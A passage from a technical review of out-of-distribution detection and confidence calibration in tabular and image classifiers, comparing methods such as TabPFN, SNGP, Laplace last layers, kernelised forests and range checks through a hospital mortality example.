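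Changing the entities lowered AUROC by 0.051 for CatBoost and by 0.021 for TabM, a network that imitates an ensemble of MLPs. AUROC fell by 0.085 to 0.092 for three tabular foundation models. Each drop is measured from the model's own starting AUROC, so the drops don't show which model detects new classes best. But a detector tested only on patients from familiar wards may do worse in a new ward than it did in testing.

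### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN predict new rows from a labelled training table, which researchers call the context. Wu and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why their confidence might fall on unfamiliar rows. It gives class y the probability

p(y | x) = (απ_y + Σᵢ βᵢ[yᵢ = y]) / (α + Σᵢ βᵢ)

where π_y is a prior probability, α is the strength of that prior, and βᵢ is the weight of context row i, which shrinks to 0 with its distance from x. The bracket is 1 if row i belongs to class y and 0 otherwise.

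Suppose two classes each have a prior probability of 0.5, α is 1, and ten context patients each have a weight of 1. If nine of them survived, the predicted chance of survival is (0.5 + 9)/11, or 0.864. For a new patient farther from these ten, where each weight has dropped to 0.01, it is (0.5 + 0.09)/1.1, or 0.536. The prediction returns toward the prior with distance, much as some image networks revert to an average prediction.

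A real transformer need not behave this way. Standard attention rescales its weights to add up to 1 however far away the context rows are, so the context doesn't automatically lose influence. Results vary between tables. On a table of fetal heart recordings, TabPFN v2's confidence in correctly classified rows fell with distance from the context more than twice as steeply as that of trees or RealMLP. On three other tables, it gave distant rows higher confidence, and its AUROC for detecting the missing class was between 0.13 and 0.23. Nguyen and colleagues' warning system relies on such models becoming uncertain on strongly shifted data, and these three tables are exceptions.

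On a table of hand gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar entities, 0.76 for the missing class, and 0.51 for known classes from new entities. The missing class therefore looked more familiar than known classes from new entities, and the AUROC was 0.177. The AUROC averaged 0.566 over all 14 tables with new entities.

Artificial changes had a milder effect on a variant of TabPFN for tables with very many features. On one dataset, *GOTabPFN* (2026) reports a mean confidence of 0.967 on familiar rows, 0.810 on random noise, 0.795 after a column-wise permutation and 0.883 when all features were blank. Confidence fell in each case, but a doctor who saw a confidence of 0.8 would be unlikely to suspect that the input was noise.

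When the target is a number, TabPFN can predict like a tree ensemble outside its training data but still give wider uncertainty intervals there. In *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025), the model received 31 noisy points of a simple function between −1 and 1 and made predictions for inputs from −4.5 to 4.5. Outside the data, its predictions stayed near the last observed level. For a straight line, the average width of its 95% interval grew from 0.39 inside the data to 5.92 outside, and the wider intervals contained 98% of the true values. For x², the intervals outside the data were about twice as wide as for the line but contained only 68% of the true values. An ordinary boosted ensemble cannot widen its interval in this way because of clipping.

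TabPFN v2.5 sometimes follows a trend as well. *TabularMath* (2026) tested models on tables built from school mathematics problems, with targets beyond the training range. TabPFN v2.5 had a median R² of 0.76. Always predicting the highest training value, which is the most a tree ensemble can predict, gave −1.67. TabPFN v2.5 got the exact answer only 7.8% of the time. Version 2's predictions were flat, and the difference could come from the newer model or from the tables.

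TabPFN therefore doesn't behave like any single older model. Its confidence often falls outside the training data, which most resembles reversion, but on some tables it rises with distance, as in a ReLU network. Most of the evidence is about version 2, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a later version.

Even on familiar data, higher accuracy does not guarantee more reliable confidence. In *High Performance, Low Reliability*, De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models on 112 datasets. They turned each prediction into a set of possible classes, using a threshold that should put the true class in 90% of the sets. They then grouped the sets by size and reported the lowest percentage that any group achieved. This averaged about 50% for four foundation models and 54% for three boosted models, although the foundation models were better at distinguishing the classes. On 20 noisy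 artificial datasets, the gap was much larger, with 61% for the foundation models and 84% for the boosted ones.

Part of this gap could come from the measure. A very accurate model can produce empty sets at a 90% target, and an empty set never contains the true class. The published formula does not exclude empty sets, so it may penalise accurate models.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

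Ulmer and colleagues found that a model can predict well on unfamiliar inputs and poorly on inputs that look familiar. When they plotted MIMIC-III and eICU in the same feature space, the two databases hardly overlapped, yet networks trained on one still predicted mortality well on the other. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have sent every patient from the new database for review, but this would have done little to improve the predictions.

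The models predicted death less accurately for emergency admissions, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 on the general test data. Yet their uncertainty distinguished these patients from others no better than guessing. Doctors would have received worse predictions without a warning, and might have noticed only after treating several such patients.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong predictions are more closely linked for some kinds of input than for others. A model that knows only the old diseases always misdiagnoses a patient with a new one, so detecting the new class also detects the error. An error in a feature that no tree uses cannot change the trees' prediction. It may still be worth detecting, because a record that lists a heart rate of 7,000 could have other wrong entries too.

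Some experiments do not separate unfamiliar inputs from inputs that are hard to predict. In *Representation Learning on Out of Distribution in Tabular Data*, Ginanjar, Li and colleagues (2025) compared networks and boosted trees on supposedly unfamiliar rows from ten public tables. They selected the rows using two detectors with hand-set thresholds, then checked the selection by confirming that a simple model did worse on them. On the Adult income data, the simple model's accuracy was 0.783 on an ordinary test set and 0.267 on the selected rows. Random guessing between two classes would give about 0.5, so the selection apparently favoured rows that the simple model got wrong. These rows may describe people who resemble those in the training data but whose incomes are hard to predict.

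## Making confidence fall with distance

A hospital can redesign its models to become less confident far from the training data, or add a separate check for unfamiliar records. Far from the data, some redesigned models give every class the same probability, which for the mortality model means a risk of 0.5. Others predict the class shares, which in the earlier example still meant a confidence of 0.88, too high for a detector that flags only low-confidence predictions.

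### Outputs that fade with distance

A radial basis function (RBF) network scores each class by adding up bumps centred on the training examples:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Here xₗ is a training example, αₖₗ is its learned weight for class k, and γ sets the width of the bumps. Far from every training example, all the bumps are close to 0, so the logits are too, and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K.

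Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues specifies how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let α be the largest of these sums. Every probability is then within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(α / ln(1 + Kε))

The proof uses the fact that two logits can differ by at most α exp(−γr²), and the condition keeps this difference below ln(1 + Kε). With two classes, γ = 1, α = 20 and ε = 0.05, the required distance is 2.3. After standardisation, a temperature of 370 °C is 328 units above the highest training value, so the network would return a risk of 0.5.

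This guarantee covers every direction and gives an explicit distance. Hein and colleagues left proving a similar guarantee for a class of ordinary neural networks as an open problem. One drawback of RBF networks is that, on raw inputs, they measure distance with every feature, including those unrelated to mortality.

Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, build similar behaviour into the activation function. Their units return 0 for a negative sum s, and for a positive one a value proportional to

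s^(ν − 1/2) exp(−λs)

where ν controls smoothness and λ the rate of decay. With ν = 3/2 and λ = √3, this is 0.18 at s = 1 and 0.0000003 at s = 10. A tanh unit settles at 1 or −1 far from the data, but these units switch off in both directions. In a network with one hidden layer, the logits then return to the constants of the output layer, which are the same in almost every direction. Nothing forces those constants to be equal, so the far prediction need not be 0.5.

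A deep network can also measure distance in its last hidden layer, as long as earlier layers have not mapped an unfamiliar record onto familiar features. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) proposes SNGP to prevent such mapping. SNGP uses spectral normalisation to limit how much each layer can stretch distances, and replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose variance grows away from the training examples.

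The limit on stretching also prevents collapse if the layers have shortcuts. If a layer computes x + g(x), and g stretches distances by at most a factor c below 1, the distance between any two inputs shrinks to no less than 1 − c times its original value. With c = 0.5 and three layers, two records that start 333 units apart stay at least 41 units apart. SNGP normalises the weights at every training step but adds only a small overhead at prediction time, because it needs one network instead of ten.

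### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to lower confidence without changing the architecture. Their first method, CEDA, mixes noise images into the training data and minimises

average cross-entropy on real images + λ × average of maxₖ ln pₖ(z) over noise images z

The second term penalises the network for being confident about noise. Half of each batch consists of noise images, which are either random pixels or training images with their pixels shuffled, blurred and rescaled to full contrast.

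The second method, ACET, starts from each noise image and uses 40 gradient steps to find the image that the network classifies most confidently, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. It then trains the network to be less confident on that image. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so the lowest possible value is 0.1.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
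|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Neither method increased the error rate on familiar photographs, which was 8.87% with ordinary training and with CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. But neither made any difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10.

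Training on noise does not guarantee low confidence far from the training data, because the trained model is still a ReLU network. In the earlier test with scaled noise images, ACET raised the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 28.1 to 49.8 for house numbers, but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. The factor became extremely large only for handwritten digits.

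A hospital could make noise records by drawing every value from a range twice as wide as the training range. But with 30 features, only about one such record in 35 million would have at most one value out of range. The network would learn to lower its confidence on records with many values out of range, and might learn little about records with a single misplaced decimal point.

Outlier exposure, a related method, trains the network on real unfamiliar images instead of noise. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection of most new classes for a CIFAR-10 network. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, because the network had learned to make low-confidence predictions for a wide range of images. In a hospital, the same effect could worsen predictions for patients from a new ward.

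### An extra class for everything else

Another approach adds a class for unfamiliar inputs. With an ordinary linear logit, this class has no special advantage far from the data, where one of the known classes may grow faster. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, therefore compute its logit from the squares of the last-layer features Gⱼ:

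z = Σⱼ wⱼ Gⱼ(x)² + b

The weights wⱼ are all positive, so when the features grow in proportion to distance, the extra class's logit grows quadratically, while the known classes' logits grow at most linearly. The paper proves that no known class's probability can tend to 1. It also proves that in a ReLU network, under a condition much like that of the divergence theorem, the extra class eventually has the highest probability along almost every ray.

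The proof does not establish the distance at which the extra class becomes the most probable. Suppose a single feature equals the distance t, the two known classes have logits 3t and 0, and the extra class has logit 0.1t² − 5. At t = 15 the logits are 45, 0 and 17.5, so the network is almost certain of the first class. The extra class's logit exceeds the first class's only beyond about t = 32.

Training has to bring this point closer to the data, and Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 random images to do this. The table compares their method, PreLoad, with others by the percentage of unfamiliar images each method accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The first column is for noise multiplied by 10,000, and the other columns are averages over six more realistic test sets.

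| Method | CIFAR-10, scaled noise | CIFAR-10, realistic | CIFAR-100, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100 | 51.1 | 77.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 100 | 11.7 | 60.2 |
| Extra class, linear logit | 20 | 5.7 | 27.5 |
| Extra class, squared features (PreLoad) | 0 | 6.0 | 25.9 |
| Gaussian mixture fitted to the features | 0 | 38.0 | 66.0 |

Squaring the features solved the scaled-noise problem, but the linear version did about as well on the realistic images. Most of the improvement over the ordinary network on those images came from the 300,000 examples.

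The choice of examples matters a great deal. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Hospitals have no obvious equivalent of a large collection of random images, although they could create examples of expected errors, such as misplaced decimal points.

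### Uncertain weights in the last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, keep the trained network and replace only the last layer's fixed weights with a normal distribution around them. They obtain it with a Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature of the training loss: the more sharply the loss rises when a weight changes, the smaller that weight's variance. For two classes, averaging over this distribution gives approximately the probability sigmoid(z), with

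z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is the list of last-layer features, μ the trained weights, and Σ their covariance matrix. The numerator is the ordinary logit. The denominator grows with the logit's variance, so it pulls the probability towards 0.5 without changing the predicted class.

If φ grows in proportion to distance, so do the numerator and, eventually, the denominator. Their ratio approaches a constant, and Theorem 2.4 bounds the far confidence by

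sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min))

where λ_min is the smallest variance that Σ has in any direction. The bound is below 1 but depends on the weights and their variance, and it can be well above 0.5. The table shows the confidence for one feature φ with a mean weight of 2.

| φ | Fixed weight | Variance 1 | Variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.845 | 0.777 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.831 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.961 | 0.831 |

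In this example, confidence still rises with distance, but towards a lower limit. A detector based on low confidence would therefore rate the far input as less suspicious than a familiar one in the same direction. The method detects far inputs in directions that the training data constrain poorly, where the variance is large. A temperature of 370 °C might not be detected, because the training data may determine the effect of temperature quite precisely.

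Noise images usually lie in such directions. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and noise multiplied by 100, the AUROC of confidence rose from 0.113 to 0.995. Average confidence on the noise was 0.506, but average confidence on familiar images also fell, from 0.963 to 0.764. A larger variance lowers confidence on both kinds of image, and Kristiadi and colleagues used noise images to choose a variance that balanced the two effects.

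The theorem covers only two-class problems. On ten-class problems, with noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method reached an AUROC of 1.000 for CIFAR-10 but only 0.096 for handwritten digits, where average confidence on the noise was still 0.999. An approximation over all layers raised the AUROC for digits to 0.973, but predicting the test set took 21.5 seconds, compared with 0.9 for the last-layer method and 0.4 for the original network.

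Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the remaining overconfidence to the logit's variance growing too slowly. With finitely many features, the variance grows with the square of distance, so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the logit. They add a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many ReLU features and whose variance grows with the cube of distance. The ratio of the logit to its standard deviation then falls towards 0, and the probability towards 0.5. For example, if the logit is 2t and its variance t³, the confidence is 0.845 at t = 1 and 0.544 at t = 333, the standardised value of 370 °C. The extension works on an already trained Bayesian network and doesn't change its predictions near the data.

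### Gaussian kernels in place of leaves and polytopes

*Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* (Dey, LeVine and colleagues, 2022) describes how to turn any trained forest into the modified forest mentioned earlier, whose predictions return to the class shares with distance. The same procedure works for ReLU networks. It keeps the cells into which the model divides the input space, but replaces the constant or affine function in each cell with a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped bump.

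1. Train the forest or network as usual.
2. For each class, group the training examples by cell. In a forest, examples share a cell if they reach the same leaf in every tree. In a network, they share one if they activate the same units.
3. For each cell, give every training example of that class a weight. In a forest, the weight is the share of trees in which the example reaches the same leaf as the cell's own examples, so 300 matches in 500 trees give 0.6. In a network, it is exp(−d/h), where d measures how far the values in each layer depart from the cell's affine functions and h sets the size of the neighbourhood. Very small weights become 0.
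4. Fit the mean and covariance of the cell's Gaussian to the weighted examples.
5. Add up the Gaussians of each class, in proportion to the number of examples in each cell. The sum estimates f(x | k), how common inputs like x are within class k.
6. Add the same small constant δ to every class's estimate, and apply Bayes' rule.

The constant is

δ = (lowest density of any training example within its own class) / (C N)

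where N is the number of training examples and C is a constant chosen by the developer. Without δ, the method could fail far from the data. Suppose the estimated densities for a distant record are 10⁻⁴⁰ for death and 10⁻⁶⁰ for survival. Both are practically 0, but their ratio is 10²⁰, so Bayes' rule would predict death with near certainty. If the lowest training density is 0.01, C is 1 and N is 1,000, δ is 0.00001. It outweighs both densities, and the prediction returns to the class shares. Near the data, where the densities might be 0.2 and 0.05, δ has almost no effect.

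Dey and colleagues tested this on five artificial patterns with two features and two equally common classes. The training data lay in a square from −1 to 1 on each feature, and the unfamiliar points surrounded it, out to −5 and 5. The table gives AUROCs for detecting the unfamiliar points.

| Pattern | Forest | Forest with kernels | Network | Network with kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gaussian clusters | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
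| Spirals | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Concentric circles | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Sine waves | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Polynomials | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

The ordinary forests' results depended on how the classes were arranged. They did worst on the concentric circles, where the outer circle belongs to a single class. This is what we would expect if the labels at the edge determine the prediction. All five networks scored below 0.5.

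When two classes are equally common, returning to the class shares gives a confidence of 0.5. In the mortality model, the class shares themselves give high confidence, so the hospital could instead flag every record for which δ is larger than all the estimated densities. A harder problem is that a covariance matrix for 30 features has 465 separate values to estimate, and many cells hold only a few patients. Success with two features is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on hospital records.

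### Unusual combinations of leaves

An ordinary tree ensemble also records, for every input, which leaf it reaches in each tree. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, use this to find adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. They count the trees in which two inputs reach different leaves, and define

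OC-score(x) = smallest count between x and any training example with the same predicted class

using only training examples that the model classifies correctly. A high score means that no such example shares most of the input's leaves.

There are usually far more possible combinations of leaves than training examples. Devos and colleagues counted 385,214 combinations for just eight small trees on a housing dataset with about 20,600 examples. They tested the score on eight datasets with boosted trees, random forests, and forests trained to resist adversarial examples. The score detected adversarial examples better than uncertainty, two general outlier detectors, and a method borrowed from neural networks. Computing it doesn't require a second model, but does require storing the leaves of the training examples for comparison.

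The score can detect unfamiliar combinations even when the prediction is confident. In the earlier example, with one tree for each rare condition, the leaves of the patient with both conditions differ from those of every training patient in at least one tree. Patients with one condition or neither match other patients exactly and score 0.

Distance outside the training range does not have this effect. Under the clipping rule, a record with a temperature of 370 °C reaches the same leaves as an otherwise identical record with 41.8 °C, so both get the same OC-score. If a training patient with a high fever also reaches those leaves, the score is 0. Counting how many training examples share the leaves has the same weakness.

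*Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses clipping to detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing new inputs with one another instead of with the training data. Suppose a model was trained on temperatures in Celsius, and a new device sends it 100 patients' temperatures in Fahrenheit, all around 98.6. Every split on temperature sends these patients the same way, so they share leaves more often than 100 ordinary patients would. The method flags inputs that share a leaf with the other new inputs in unusually many trees.

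The method's AUROC was at least 0.974 on three tables, each tested against the other two and against two kinds of random data. The unfamiliar data in these tests were very different from the training data, however, and the method needs a batch of records that are unfamiliar in the same way. One of the paper's theorems does not hold in general. According to it, new inputs always share all their leaves if their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them, does not overlap that of the training data. But the 100 patients' temperatures are all outside the training range, and a tree that splits on age still puts young and old patients in different leaves.

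### Checking the inputs directly

The simplest check compares each value in a record with the lowest and highest values of that feature in the training data. Suppose the hospital has ten ReLU networks and ten boosted models, and flags any record with a TU above 0.5 or an EU above 0.1. All ten networks learned the slope of 0.02 from the earlier example, and all ten boosted models learned a risk of 0.9 for patients with a high fever.

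| Check | Result for the record with 370 °C | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ReLU networks | Risk 0.9987 from each; TU 0.010, EU 0 | No |
| Ten boosted models | Risk 0.9 from each; TU 0.325, EU 0 | No |
| Range check | 370 °C is outside 33 °C to 41.8 °C | Yes |

The range check only requires storing each feature's minimum and maximum, and it works even for features that no tree uses. It misses any unfamiliar record whose values are all within range, such as a new combination of familiar values or a temperature of 37 °C mistyped as 40. If the training data already contain a temperature mistyped as 370, the check will also miss later records with the same error, so limits set by doctors may be safer than limits taken from the data.

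Range checks also flag some ordinary patients. For a continuous feature, a new patient from the same population has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside the range of n training patients. With 30 such features, the checks flag at most 0.6% of ordinary patients if there are 10,000 training patients, and about 26% if there are 200 and the features are independent.

Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance from a record to the closest training records, so they can detect unusual combinations. With many features, however, small errors are hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between records. Two random patients with 30 independent standardised features are typically about 7.7 units apart. An error that changes an average temperature of 37 °C to 40 °C raises this distance only to 8.3. A temperature of 370 °C would make the distance obviously large, but a range check would also catch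 it.

Isolation forests, one of the outlier detectors that Devos and colleagues used for comparison, repeatedly split the data on a random feature, at a random threshold between that feature's lowest and highest values. Unusual records tend to end up alone after fewer splits. Because the thresholds lie within the training range, the clipping rule applies too, so 370 °C gets the same score as 41.8 °C. Even that score may not be unusual, because in a table with 30 features, a path of eight splits has only about a 24% chance of including a split on temperature.

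*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021) found that, on images, a supervised detector trained with arbitrary images as stand-ins for unfamiliar data was more reliable than an unsupervised one. Like the extra class, such a detector depends on examples of what it should reject.

Density models estimate p(x), how common inputs like x are in the training data. A low density can indicate an unfamiliar record, but some unusual records have a high density because they combine the most common values. With 30 independent, normally distributed features, the density is highest where every feature equals its mean, yet hardly any patient is close to average in all 30. If software filled every field of an empty record with the training mean, that record would therefore get the highest density of all.

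Li and colleagues give a simpler example of the gap between density and detection. Familiar data follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.855, because it treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 ranks larger values as more unusual and reaches 0.921. But if the unfamiliar data were centred on −2, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.079. The best score to use therefore depends on the unfamiliar data.

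The same problem appears in larger models. As Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features worse, it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The training loss of a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, did not distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

### Is a classifier's uncertainty the right thing to measure?

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to these scores addresses the basic problem. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known class to choose, but detection requires determining whether the input came from a different distribution. Training a model to distinguish cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane.

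Scoring inputs by distance in the network's feature space, instead of by the network's confidence, does not necessarily make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs, whose features overlapped heavily with those of cats. A distance score based on the features had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

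Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, using the correct labels, to estimate the best result any detector could achieve. Even with the largest image model they tested, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on the hardest images. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear detector might separate features that a linear one can't.

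They object to EU because it should vanish as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment with a Bayesian last layer, more training data did make detection worse. But the argument holds only if enough familiar data determines the model everywhere, which can be true of a single linear layer but need not be true of boosted trees. In the dataset with the heart-shaped hole, no amount of data outside the hole would determine the predictions inside it. EU also detected song rows better on Malinin and colleagues' large tables than on most of the smaller ones.

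Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, draw a different conclusion from similar evidence. They argue that a model needs a third kind of uncertainty, about whether the input belongs to the domain at all, and that it should therefore represent the joint distribution

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

An ordinary classifier estimates only the second factor. They argue in part that EU cannot exceed ln M for an ensemble of M members, so different degrees of unfamiliarity can produce the same value. With two classes, the limit is ln 2 regardless of the number of members, as in the earlier 5–5 split. A limit alone does not prevent detection, because a score can reach its maximum on every unfamiliar record and stay below it on every familiar one.

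Aldomà and colleagues also tested five networks on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers. They scored the images in several ways, removed those with the worst scores, and measured accuracy on the rest. EU worked least well, AU and confidence did better, and confidence combined with p(x) did best. The combined score used the true p(x), which no real system would have, so the test shows the approach's potential but not how well it would work in practice. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) tested a model that combines a classifier with an estimated density. Removing the density estimate left detection close to random, and removing the classifier left accuracy close to random.

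Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that p(x) may be too difficult to learn for images and text. It should be easier to learn for hospital tables, which have fewer features, but Li and colleagues' objection still applies. Even with a perfect p(x), determining how likely an input is to come from some other source also requires p(x | OOD), the distribution of unfamiliar inputs. A hospital can approximate this distribution for known problems by multiplying real values by 10 or converting them to Fahrenheit, but not for a disease that nobody has described.

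Another reply is that both kinds of uncertainty are useful. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), an extended account of SNGP, argues that distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary are equally important. SNGP's prediction combines them, because it depends on both the logit's size and its variance. Aldomà and colleagues concede that in their own proposal, which also uses a single number, a poor score does not show which kind of uncertainty caused it. A doctor would want to know the cause, because a mistyped temperature needs correcting, while a patient who resembles those in the training data but has an uncertain prognosis may need another test.
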